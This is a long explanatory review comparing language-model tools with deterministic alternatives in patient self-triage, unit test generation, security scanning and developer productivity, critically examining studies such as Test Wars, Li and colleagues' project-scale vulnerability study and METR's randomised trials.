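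Brown's comparison is more recent but smaller. It tested NHS 111 online, ChatGPT with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the simple question of whether the patient in each of ten cases should go to the emergency department. Each tool got nine right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. NHS 111 online's one error was telling someone with a sudden, sight-threatening rise in eye pressure to expect a call from a nurse, while both chatbots' error was sending a patient with an uncomplicated kidney infection to hospital. Brown wrote and classified the cases alone, and ran each one only once per tool.

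Ilicki and colleagues tested the Swedish checker on harder cases. They wrote vignettes based on 69 cases from 2010 to 2021 that the telephone service had triaged wrongly and that healthcare providers had reported to the national inspectorate. Seven doctors entered each vignette as if they were the patient. The checker's urgency rating was correct in 91% of the 390 trials included in the analysis, and correct or too high in 94%.

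This does not show that the checker beats the nurses. The sample contains only calls that went wrong on the telephone, so any other method would probably have done better on them. A fair comparison would include the calls the nurses got right. The cases were also unusually urgent, so a tool that told everyone to seek care immediately would have scored 75% on accuracy and 100% on safety in the same 390 trials.

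Two other design choices favour the checker. Its rules come from the same protocol that defined the right answers, and the researchers left out 93 of the 483 trials because the vignette was too vague or the doctor had entered the wrong symptoms. Some of the researchers work for Platform24, a Swedish company that supplies digital triage software.

All 25 cases of under-triage came from four vignettes, which the checker got wrong in five, six, seven and seven of their seven original trials. Two of these vignettes exposed gaps in the checker's questions. The other two involved children with unusual thirst or urination. The checker's makers had deliberately lowered the urgency for such children if they had no other danger signs. People can find faults like these and correct the rules.

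A deterministic tool still gives different results when people describe the same case differently. In 58 trials, doctors working from a written vignette left out a symptom or added one. The checker's advice fit what they typed, but a patient who did the same could get the wrong advice, as many did with the chatbots in the Oxford trial.

### Repeated runs on Japanese vignettes

Chatbots' answers to the same message also vary between runs. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) measured this by running Japanese vignettes repeatedly through GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model. The model had to choose one of ten actions, from waiting to calling an ambulance, and gave 3,342 valid answers.

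Harada varied a setting that controls how random the output is. The most common answer to an urgent case appeared in about 45% of runs with the usual amount of randomness and in more than 90% with almost none. But at every setting, at least 99.7% of the answers to urgent cases recommended less urgent action than the audit's standard required. For a sudden, severe headache, the most common recommendation was self-care.

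That failure rate almost certainly overstates the danger of current chatbots. The prompt told the model to behave like a layperson and avoid diagnosis, so it may have been imitating what an ordinary person would do. The test included only six urgent scenarios, and Harada based the acceptable answers on published Japanese guidance, without a panel of doctors. The model also often added that the person should act immediately, but the main score didn't count this.

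### What a head-to-head test would need

Ramaswamy and colleagues have published their vignettes, but typing them into a symptom checker would not be a fair test. A checker may ask 20 questions, and a short vignette answers only some of them. Each case would need a fuller script so that a tester could answer whatever either tool asked. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend such scripted answers for testing chatbots, because they scored the first reply in their own experiments as if the conversation ended there.

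Such a test would need only about 235 emergency scripts to rule out a ten-point loss in accuracy, by the usual formula for tests that run both tools on the same cases. This assumes that the tools are equally accurate overall and that exactly one of them is right on 30% of emergencies. The original study's main analysis had four emergency vignettes.

Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues argue that vignettes are not enough, because real illness at home is vaguer than a written case and most of it never reaches a doctor. They would recruit people in advance, record their symptoms as they arise, follow them up, and have a panel of doctors decide afterwards what care each person had needed. They want at least 310 episodes of life-threatening illness, to measure accuracy in those cases to within about five percentage points. If one in 200 uses of a symptom checker is for such an illness, the study would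 need 62,000 episodes in total. They apply the same standard to chatbots as to older symptom checkers.

Finding enough users should be the easy part, since following them up is what costs money. According to Advisory Board, OpenAI says that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, so 62,000 episodes is under 0.2% of one day's users. (Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release on the ChatGPT Health study, wrongly attributes all 40 million to ChatGPT Health.)

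### A chatbot that follows flowcharts

In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built TriageMD, a hybrid system that keeps the fixed rules and uses a language model for the conversation. The rules are 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's *Family Medical Guide*, a home reference book. Each chart is a series of yes/no questions that ends in advice, such as seeing a doctor.

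The patient first gives their age, sex and main complaint. A search program compares the complaint with the description of each chart and lists the ten closest, and a language model picks one. The system then asks the chart's questions in everyday language. After each reply, the model checks whether it is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds sure. The system repeats the question until it gets a clear yes or no, so unlike an ordinary chatbot, it can't skip a question that the chart requires. The final advice comes from the chart, and a doctor can check the path afterwards or edit the chart.

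Liu and colleagues report 99.1% accuracy in navigating the charts on 37,200 simulated patient replies, which ranged from a plain "nope" to vague and irrelevant answers. If the system was uncertain how to read a reply, that counted as acceptable, since it would stop and check with the patient.

The 99.1% applies to single replies, not whole conversations. If a chart takes eight questions and errors are independent, the system would follow it without error in about 93% of conversations. The system was less accurate at choosing the chart. Its first choice was right for 84.7% of 2,000 simulated opening statements, and the right chart was among the search program's top three for 95.3%. Multiplying 84.7% by 93% suggests that about 79% of conversations would start on the right chart and follow it correctly for eight questions. The share with correct advice could be higher, because neighbouring charts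 sometimes lead to the same recommendation.

Language models also wrote the simulated patients, basing each opening statement on the description of the chart it was supposed to match. A real person may have symptoms that belong to two charts, or may mention a less important symptom first. The system's first choice of chart was right for about 90% of the statements written by GPT-4o and 80% of those written by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so wording mattered even among simulated patients. Replies to chart questions were tested one at a time, so no simulated patient had to complete a whole conversation. The system judged about three-quarters of vague replies too uncertain to act on, and a sick person may not tolerate being asked again so often.

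The simulation also did not test whether the charts give the right advice for a particular patient, or whether people would follow it. Liu and colleagues say the system needs testing with real patients. They did not run their simulated patients through an ordinary symptom checker or a chatbot without flowcharts, so the study has no score from either to compare with the 99.1%.

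## Language models against test generators and security scanners

Fair head-to-head tests are scarce in triage but easy to run in software, because two tools can work on the same code without anyone acting as a patient. Language models compete here with two older kinds of program. Test generators write small checks that show whether other code works. *Static analysers*, or scanners, read code without running it and warn about likely security flaws.

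### How the older tools work

A *unit test* runs one small piece of a program and compares the result with the correct one. Suppose a ticket machine has a function that takes a passenger's age and returns the fare, which is half price for passengers 65 and older. A unit test might enter 70 and check that the function returns half the full fare.

EvoSuite, the best-established test generator for the programming language Java, searches for useful inputs. It starts with random tests and measures how close each one came to code that no test has reached yet. If that code gives half price to customers above a certain age, for example, a test with an age of 60 comes closer than one with an age of 20. EvoSuite keeps the closer test, alters it, combines it with others, and repeats this until its time runs out. It fills in the expected results by recording what the program returned.

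Kex, another Java tool, uses *symbolic execution*. It treats the age as an unknown, works out the condition for reaching each part of the code (65 or over, or under 65), and finds a value that meets that condition. Search works poorly when no input can be nearly right, such as when the program checks whether an object exists. Symbolic execution works poorly on large programs because they have too many possible paths.

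Static analysers check code against written rules. CodeQL, made by the code-hosting company GitHub, turns a program into a database and runs queries on it. A typical query looks for a route by which text from an untrusted user can reach a database command without passing through a function that makes it safe. These tools find only the kinds of flaw their rules cover, and they need a list of the relevant functions in the project.

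Researchers usually judge tests by two measures. *Code coverage* is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, where a branch is one of the routes the program can take at a decision. It doesn't show whether a test would detect a mistake. *Mutation score* measures this more directly. A tester plants small bugs in the program, one at a time, and counts the share that make at least one test fail.

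Two tests, with ages 30 and 70, run every line of the fare function, so code coverage is 100%. If a planted bug changes "65 or over" to "over 65", both tests pass because neither uses an age of exactly 65. If another charges older passengers the full fare, the test with age 70 fails. The tests catch one of the two planted bugs, a mutation score of 50%.

### Three test generators on 136 real bugs

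In *Test Wars*, Abdullin, Derakhshanfar and Panichella (2025) compared EvoSuite and Kex with TestSpark, a tool that asks a language model to write the tests. They used bugs that open-source Java projects had fixed in 2023, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on the fixes. For each bug, every tool had two to three minutes to write tests for the class (a self-contained unit of Java code) containing the bug. They ran every tool ten times because EvoSuite's search is random and language models vary between runs. The TestSpark figures below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the four models they tried.

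| | EvoSuite | Kex | TestSpark with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that compiled | 97.3% | 99.99% | 58.0% |
| Lines run, on average | 46.4% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| Branches run, on average | 34.9% | 24.7% | 24.6% |
| Real bugs reproduced, out of 136 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

More than 40% of the language model's tests were useless as they stood because they didn't compile, meaning their source code couldn't be turned into something a computer can run.

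To check whether the tests would detect the real bugs, the researchers ran them on the code before and after its developers fixed it, and counted a bug as reproduced if the results differed. TestSpark reproduced none. Kex and EvoSuite reproduced 16 between them, including two that both reproduced, and all three tools missed the other 120. Counting any difference in results is generous, because it includes tests that record the faulty behaviour as correct. Such a test passes before the fix and fails after it, so a developer who ran it on the faulty code would have seen nothing wrong.

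On mutation score, by contrast, Abdullin and colleagues write in their abstract that the language model significantly outperforms the older tools. Yet EvoSuite had the highest average score, 30.6%. TestSpark, the language-model tool, had the highest median, 6.3%, and the most wins in class-by-class comparisons, with EvoSuite close behind.

A tool can have a lower average than another and still do better on most classes. In an invented example with five classes, tool A catches 90%, 80%, 0%, 0% and 0% of the planted bugs, and tool B catches 30%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 5%. Tool A has an average of 34% and a median of 0%. Tool B has an average of 15% and a median of 10%, and it does better on three of the five classes. If the classes are about the same size, tool A catches more than twice as many planted bugs in total. The average is more useful for choosing a tool for a whole program, while the median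 describes what a developer gets on a typical class. Among the real tools tested, the highest median was 6%, which is low.

A company could use this one study to recommend EvoSuite for code coverage, Kex for catching real bugs, or the language model for mutation score. Catching real bugs is closest to the purpose of testing, but that result is based on very few successes, and 99 of the 136 bugs came from two projects.

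Oddly, GPT-4o had the best median on planted bugs but found no real ones. Abdullin and colleagues examined 32 classes by hand and found that GPT-4o often wrote more and better expected results than the older tools, perhaps because a model can predict from the code what a function is meant to return. That would help it catch planted bugs in any class where its tests compile. But its coverage fell more sharply than that of the other tools as classes grew longer and more dependent on the rest of the project, and real bugs may be more common in such classes.

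The researchers had contributed to all three tools. Abdullin developed Kex, the other two helped to write TestSpark, and Panichella co-designed the search method that EvoSuite used. Any bias from this probably balances out. The choice of bugs, however, favours EvoSuite. The researchers dropped 63 of the original 199 bugs because the projects needed a newer version of Java than EvoSuite supports. A team whose program needs a newer version would have to count those bugs as cases where EvoSuite produces no tests.

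### Readable tests that mostly fail to compile

Ouédraogo, Kaboré and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering in LLMs for automated unit test generation*, asked four models from OpenAI and Mistral AI for tests of 690 Java classes. They used five prompt styles with 30 attempts each, requesting 216,300 files in total. They also ran EvoSuite 30 times on each of the 659 classes it could handle.

About 171,000 of the models' files were grammatical Java, but only 20,530 compiled, or 9.5% of all attempts. Of the 16,560 files that EvoSuite wrote, 98.7% compiled. But on one of its two collections of code, EvoSuite produced no file in 22% of attempts, including every attempt on two projects. Counting those failures, it delivered a working file 83% of the time.

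The models had to test a whole class in one reply, without seeing the error messages that a programmer would use to correct a first draft. Most failures came from using names the compiler couldn't find. The wording of the prompt also mattered. With a plain request, 23% of GPT-3.5's files for one collection compiled, compared with 38% when the prompt told it to imagine three testers refining each other's ideas. Ouédraogo and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which about 70% of a model's tests ran after light repairs. So although the 9.5% is a fair measure of a model on its own, it is a poor forecast of what a programmer with a coding assistant would get.

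The models did better on readability. Ouédraogo and colleagues used an automatic scorer trained on people's judgements of code. On one collection, GPT-3.5's tests averaged 82 out of 100 against EvoSuite's 57. Only tests that compiled got a score, which left out about nine-tenths of what the models wrote, and those that compiled may well have been the simplest.

Readability is closer to user preference than to reliability, but it has practical consequences. In earlier research the paper cites, developers worked as effectively with EvoSuite's tests as with hand-written ones, but took significantly longer to maintain them and found them harder to understand. That may partly explain why, as Abdullin and colleagues note, few companies have adopted automatic test generators. Most teams write tests by hand or don't write them at all, so that is what a language model would replace. Ouédraogo and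 colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which only 48% of developers wrote tests regularly. A team with no tests might reasonably prefer a tool that produces a few readable ones, even if EvoSuite scores higher.

### How quickly a comparison goes out of date

Ouédraogo and colleagues published in March 2026, but the newest model in their study dated from December 2023. Papers on language models often have a gap like this, and *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) shows how much it can matter.

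Konstantinou and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini in four tools that researchers had built to get better tests out of older models. One cuts each method (a single function within a class) into slices, another lists the paths through the method and prompts the model for a test of each, and a third measures what the tests missed and prompts the model again. The fourth, TestSpark, supplies the model with related code. The team also gave the same model a short, plain instruction to write tests for one method at a time, with up to five rounds in which it received the error messages and could correct its work.

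On six Java projects, the plain instruction covered 50.0% of lines, while the best of the specialised tools covered 42.4%. Its mutation score was 33.8%, against at most 28.4% for the specialised tools. The paper's headline gains of 17.7% to 20.9% are relative, and equal about 6 to 7.5 percentage points. The plain instruction also came first overall with two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. It needed fewer requests to the model than the best specialised tool, but about twice as many as the one that made the fewest.

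TestSpark had the lowest line coverage with all three models, at 24% to 25%. *Test Wars* also used TestSpark for its language models, so the tool probably accounts for some of GPT-4o's deficit against EvoSuite there, though the two studies used different code and the gap may not carry over. How the tests were requested mattered as much as the tool. When Konstantinou and colleagues requested tests for a whole class at once, line coverage from the plain instruction with GPT-4o-mini fell from 50.0% to 33.5%.

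In *Test Wars*, GPT-4 failed in 1,229 of its 1,360 runs because the code was too long for it to take in. GPT-4o, which could accept far longer text, was the best of the four models. Someone who tested only GPT-4 would have concluded that language models were useless for generating tests, and a higher input limit would have overturned that finding.

A comparison between a language model and an older tool is therefore out of date once a newer model comes out, and sometimes once someone finds a better way to use the same model. The older tool also becomes outdated, as the 63 bugs beyond EvoSuite's reach show, but much more slowly. This suggests keeping the cases and the older tool's results, and rerunning only the language model side with each new model. Abdullin and colleagues published the software for their tests, and adding another tool takes a single connecting program.

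The earlier verdict cannot be assumed to hold for newer models. Konstantinou and colleagues did not run EvoSuite or Kex, so their results show that newer models need less help but not whether the plain method beats search. Schumi and Wittes warned of the same problem in drug trials that compare each new product only with the one before it.

Only 53% of the tests that GPT-4o-mini wrote for single methods passed when run. The researchers discarded the rest before measuring anything, because a test that fails on the original program can't reveal a planted bug. Most of the discarded tests were probably wrong, but any that failed because they had found a real bug were discarded too.

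### Scanners and models on ten small programs

For security flaws, the useful measures are *recall*, the share of real flaws that a tool finds, and *false positives*, the alarms it raises where there is no flaw. In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, Gnieciak and Szandala (2025) compared three scanners with three language models on ten small C# programs containing a total of 63 known flaws. The table shows their total counts across all ten programs.

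| | Warnings | Real flaws found, out of 63 | False positives | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 2 | 87% |
| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 5 | 81% |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 15 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 19 | 74% |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 13 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 52 | 18 | 74% |

GPT-4.1 found 87% of the flaws, more than four times as many as SonarQube, a scanner that more than 400,000 organisations use. GPT-4.1 also raised nearly ten times as many false alarms. Snyk Code's results were close to the models', perhaps because it uses machine learning alongside its rules.

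The paper's own averages also favour the models on false alarms. The average share of warnings that were right is 76% for GPT-4.1 and 57% for SonarQube, the reverse of the order in the table. The difference comes from four programs in which SonarQube reported nothing. Gnieciak and Szandala scored that share as zero for those programs, then averaged over all ten. This penalises SonarQube twice, because recall already reflects the flaws it missed, and the zero treats it as if it had raised only false alarms. Ordinary benchmarks similarly give a blank answer the same score as a wrong one.

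The researchers also graded the models more leniently than the scanners. A scanner's warning had to match a real flaw in every respect, including its position. The models always named the right file but the wrong lines, so the researchers did not require them to get the position right. Under the scanners' rule, all three models would have scored zero. The exception is reasonable for programs that fit on two or three printed pages, where a developer can find the flaw from a description. But in a file of several thousand lines, a warning is much less useful without the correct position.

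Some of the false alarms were ones a scanner would rarely raise. The models reported certain software libraries as outdated when the programs were using the latest versions. A model's knowledge ends with its training data, whereas scanners check against a list that their makers keep up to date.

### Whole projects and newer models

Ten tiny programs are very different from the code that companies need to protect. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 tools on full-size projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. Four were traditional scanners, and five were specialised systems that researchers built by combining language models with program analysis. The other two were general coding agents, which are language models that can search through files and run commands: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code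 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The study measured recall on 265 publicly recorded flaws. It also ran the tools on recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, whose flaws weren't known in advance, to see how many of the warnings were real. The table shows the two agents and CodeQL, which found more of the recorded flaws than any other scanner.

| | Codex | Claude Code | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
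| Known flaws found, out of 265 | 165 (62%) | 192 (72%) | 37 (14%) |
| Warnings raised in that test | 355 | 626 | 1,352 |
| Warnings on the 24 current projects | 44 | 131 | 6,874 |
| Judged real, out of those checked | 35 of 44 | 28 of 131 | 125 of 829 |
| Average charge for the model, per project | $5.38 | $9.67 | none |
| Average time per project | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |

The agents found far more of the known flaws than CodeQL and raised fewer warnings. In the C# study, by contrast, the models found more flaws but also raised more false alarms. The other scanners did about as badly as CodeQL or worse. The Clang Static Analyzer found none of the 110 flaws in C and C++ code.

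The gap may be smaller in practice, because a flaw gets a public record only after the project's existing checks have missed it. If those checks included a rule-based scanner, the flaws that scanners are good at finding never reached the list. The Swedish triage study had a similar problem, because its cases were the ones that telephone nurses had got wrong.

The other reason is that CodeQL ran with its standard rules, which don't include the names each project gives its own functions. For 50 memory leaks (places where a program fails to give back memory it has used), Li and colleagues gave the tools a list of the functions that reserve and release memory in each project. CodeQL went from 3 leaks found to 28, Codex from 34 to 45, and Claude Code from 40 to 48. The agents still found more, but about half of the leaks CodeQL first missed were due to the lack of a list that a project's own engineers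 could supply.

On the current projects, Codex's warnings were the most likely to be real, but CodeQL found more real flaws. Four-fifths of Codex's warnings were real, compared with about a fifth of Claude Code's and 15% of the CodeQL warnings that the researchers sampled. CodeQL's sample still contained 125 real flaws, far more than either agent reported, though 72 of them were in a single multimedia program. CodeQL applies its rules to every line, whereas the agents searched the code and picked out a few suspicious places. The agents had the most trouble with long files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents missed the project's own function for allocating memory, and so missed the leak that followed from it.

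Checking thousands of warnings by hand would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues had Codex judge which ones were real, including its own. Any blind spot that led Codex to raise a false warning could also lead it to accept that warning as real. People then rechecked up to five accepted and five rejected warnings for each tool on each project, and agreed with Codex on 94% of them. Codex had raised so few warnings that this check should have covered most of them. A bigger limitation is that Li and colleagues ran each model-based tool only once, so the study can't show how much the agents' findings would change on a second run.

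The specialised systems did badly. RepoAudit, for example, found 2 of the 110 known C and C++ flaws with GPT-5.4, while Codex found 66 with the same model. An elaborate procedure designed around weaker models seems to hold back a stronger one, as Konstantinou and colleagues found for test writing. The study's most alarming expenses and running times also came from the specialised systems. RepoAudit cost $1,247.66 on one project with an older Claude model, and another system took more than three days on a single project.

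GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 date from early 2026, and both companies have since released much stronger models. No one seems to have compared the autumn's models with traditional scanners, and models have been changing too quickly to guess how large the gap is now. The agents' lead in recall probably hasn't shrunk. It is harder to say whether the newer models raise fewer false alarms, because two agents built on models of about the same age differed so widely in this respect.

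### What a false alarm costs

Somebody has to read every warning. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 hours examining 355 warnings by hand, or about 25 minutes each, although that included working out why the false ones had occurred. If a reviewer also needs 25 minutes and is paid $60 an hour (an invented wage), each warning costs $25 to check.

On the 24 current projects, checking Codex's 44 warnings would then cost $1,100 and yield 35 real flaws, or about $31 per flaw. Checking Claude Code's 131 warnings would cost $3,275 and yield 28, or $117 per flaw. Checking the 829 CodeQL warnings in the sample would cost $20,725 and yield 125, or $166 per flaw. For the two general agents, checking the warnings costs far more than running the model, which adds about $4 per real flaw for Codex and $8 for Claude Code.

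A tool that costs more per flaw found can still be the better choice. On the 265 known flaws, Claude Code found 27 more than Codex and raised 271 more warnings. Checking those extra warnings would cost $6,775, or about $250 for each additional flaw. A flaw that lets a stranger read a customer database would cost a company far more, so Claude Code is the better choice if the reviewers stay alert.

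Gnieciak and Szandala point out that developers who see many false alarms pay less attention to the results and can overlook real problems. If the extra false alarms led reviewers to dismiss 15% of the real flaws on Claude Code's list, 163 would remain, two fewer than Codex found. A company can measure this effect by adding known flaws to the list and counting how many its reviewers dismiss.

The errors of a rule-based tool are also easier to dismiss in bulk. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings on the multimedia program, and 4,827 of them arose because the program's developers skip a safety check that their own conventions make unnecessary. Checking those warnings one at a time would take a reviewer about a year of full-time work, but an engineer who spotted the pattern could remove them all in an afternoon by writing an exception to the rule. Claude Code's 103 false alarms had various causes, such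 as misreading a branch or overlooking a clean-up step elsewhere in the project, and no single exception would remove them.

Review time also affects whether programmers get their work done any faster with AI, which the research group METR tested in a randomised trial.

### Giving a deterministic checker the last word

Since each kind of tool catches flaws that the other misses, several researchers have combined them. Gnieciak and Szandala recommend using language models early in development, to look for a broad range of possible flaws, and rule-based scanners where results must be dependable. Abdullin and colleagues describe CodaMosa, a test generator that relies on conventional search until its coverage stops rising and then uses a language model to suggest new tests.

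IRIS, a specialised system in Li and colleagues' study, uses a language model to label the functions in a project that could let in or misuse dangerous input. CodeQL then traces the routes between them, and the model reviews the results. With GPT-5.4, IRIS found 33 of 105 known Java flaws, compared with 17 for CodeQL alone, but Codex found 60 without this pipeline. The model's review is the last step in IRIS, so its mistakes go straight into the final list.

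Reversing the order gives a different kind of guarantee. If a deterministic tool decides whether to accept what the model writes, a mistake by the model only leads to another attempt. Konstantinou and colleagues' plain method is a weak example, because the compiler rejects tests that aren't valid Java, and the model tries again, but it accepts tests that check nothing. Planted bugs allow a stricter check. Some newer systems show the model which planted bugs no test has caught yet and prompt it for a test that catches them, and a team could keep only the tests that succeed.

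A proof checker is the strictest way to judge a model's output. Someone first states a property in a formal language, for example that for every age from 0 to 150 the function charges half fare if the passenger is 65 or over, and full fare otherwise. The model then writes a proof, a chain of small logical steps, and the checker rejects it unless every step follows from the ones before. The proof covers every age in the range, whereas a unit test tries only a few. The planted bug that changed "65 or over" to "over 65" got past two tests with full code coverage, but a sound checker would never accept a proof for that version, because the property is false at age 65.

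The alternative to a model that writes proofs is a team of specialists or, for nearly all software, no proof at all. A head-to-head test would add little, because the checker verifies each proof. It doesn't matter how often the model's attempts are wrong, as long as the checker rejects those attempts. In the terms of the search example, this turns wrong answers into missing answers, so a program gets no guarantee if the model can't find a proof for it.

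This works only where someone can write down exactly what a correct result is. TriageMD, the triage system built on flowcharts, can guarantee that a conversation follows the chart, but no program can check whether a patient has described the pain properly. Even in software, a proof covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs below a set size leaves longer inputs unproved. A person still has to read the property and decide whether it is the one that matters, because the fare function could be proved never to crash even if it charged everybody full price.

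## The METR trial of developers working with and without AI

Tests of scanners and test generators compare one program with another, but a test of an AI coding assistant compares it with a programmer using an editor, a search engine, the project's documentation and their own knowledge of the code. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a test in early 2025. Experienced developers took longer with AI but believed it had saved them time.

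### How the trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use any AI tools they liked, including none, or had to work without generative AI. Developers could use search engines either way.

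Some earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks, but AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, because it tends to write longer code and people may split one job into several. In this trial, the developers described each task before the coin flip, so the researchers could measure how long it took. Developers logged their own time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour.

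The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Each task took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models of the time.

The average time was 34% longer when AI was allowed, but by chance the coin had sent slightly harder tasks to that side. To correct for this, the researchers used the developers' forecasts as a measure of difficulty and fitted the equation

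**log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)**

AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not, so β is the difference in log completion time between tasks with and without AI allowed that had the same forecast. A β of about 0.17 means that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, which is the trial's main result. The 95% interval is 2% to 39% longer.

### What the developers believed

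For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecasts implied 76 minutes with it. After the trial, they estimated that it had taken 80 minutes, but the measured time was 119 minutes. Outside experts were even further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% time saving, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. The 19% slowdown comes mainly from hours they logged themselves, so their own records contradicted their overall impression. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the logs 24%.

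Developers probably misjudged AI's effect on their speed partly because nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who finishes in two hours with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. In the recordings, developers using AI wrote less code and searched less, but spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and the rejected ones still took time to read and test. Some developers said that working with AI felt like less effort, which they may have mistaken for speed.

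In a note on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) describes the gap between what developers believed and what was measured as firmer evidence than the slowdown. The interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero, but even its lower end, where tasks take 2% longer, is 22 percentage points from the 20% saving the developers believed in.

A company that had surveyed these developers before buying the tool for everyone would have recorded a 20% time saving. Usage figures would also have suggested a benefit, since 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. In the search experiments, people also gave high ratings to a tool that misled them, but they didn't know the right answers. The METR developers were experts judging their own work, and they still reported that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A company could reasonably accept slower work in return for a more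 pleasant job, but it would not have learned from a survey that it was making that trade.

### Objections to the result

The trial had only 16 developers, so it is better evidence about them than about programmers in general, and Becker and colleagues don't claim that their participants represent most software developers. They calculated the main confidence interval by treating the tasks as the sample. When they grouped the results by developer, one method gave similar intervals, and another, which resampled the developers as well as their tasks, gave somewhat wider ones. The main interval starts at only 2%, so a wider one may well include zero.

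The projects were also unusually old and large, averaging ten years and 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. Becker and colleagues agree that this probably contributed to the slowdown. The developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, and one said that AI behaved like a new contributor who puts changes in the wrong place. Earlier trials with short set exercises had found large gains, including 56% in one where programmers built a simple web server. Those gains are compatible with the slowdown, because an expert in familiar code is a much stronger baseline than a programmer starting from nothing.

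The objection that the developers lacked practice with Cursor is harder to settle. Only 44% had used it before, although 93% had used chatbots or similar tools. METR gave them basic training, and those with previous Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others. Leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made no meaningful difference. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked about 25% faster with AI, which after publication looked like a sign that skill takes longer to build. Then a second developer told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Adding that person's tasks reduced the speedup to roughly zero, and two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

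Another possibility is that developers did more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, though that difference could be due to chance, and longer code isn't necessarily better. The slowdown was smaller among developers who said their tasks had grown, which counts against this explanation.

### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks in February 2026. Negative numbers in the table mean that tasks took less time with AI.

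| | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero, so neither result alone proves it. The evidence of a change since the first trial is stronger. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, chance would produce a swing from +19% to −18% only about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes the two groups are comparable, although six of the original 16 developers did not take part again.

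METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than these figures because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

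An invented example shows how much withholding tasks can matter. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven take 14 hours by hand and 13 with AI. The trial would then measure a saving of about 7%, even with perfect random assignment and honest timekeeping.

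Random assignment makes work with and without AI comparable only for the tasks that developers submit. Some developers in the second trial also left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest ones, the recorded times for work without AI are too short. Time was also harder to measure because developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers, although it believes that their rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals.

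When developers refuse to work without a tool, that is strong evidence that they prefer it, but it doesn't show how much time the tool saves. Most of the developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down.

### Measuring without a control arm

Later studies have mostly had to find a substitute for a comparison group working without AI. The easiest is to ask workers how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can overstate value because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building a nonessential dashboard.

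Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents put the gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's first trial, which involved different people, measured a slowdown in the same period. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of ten times or more. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

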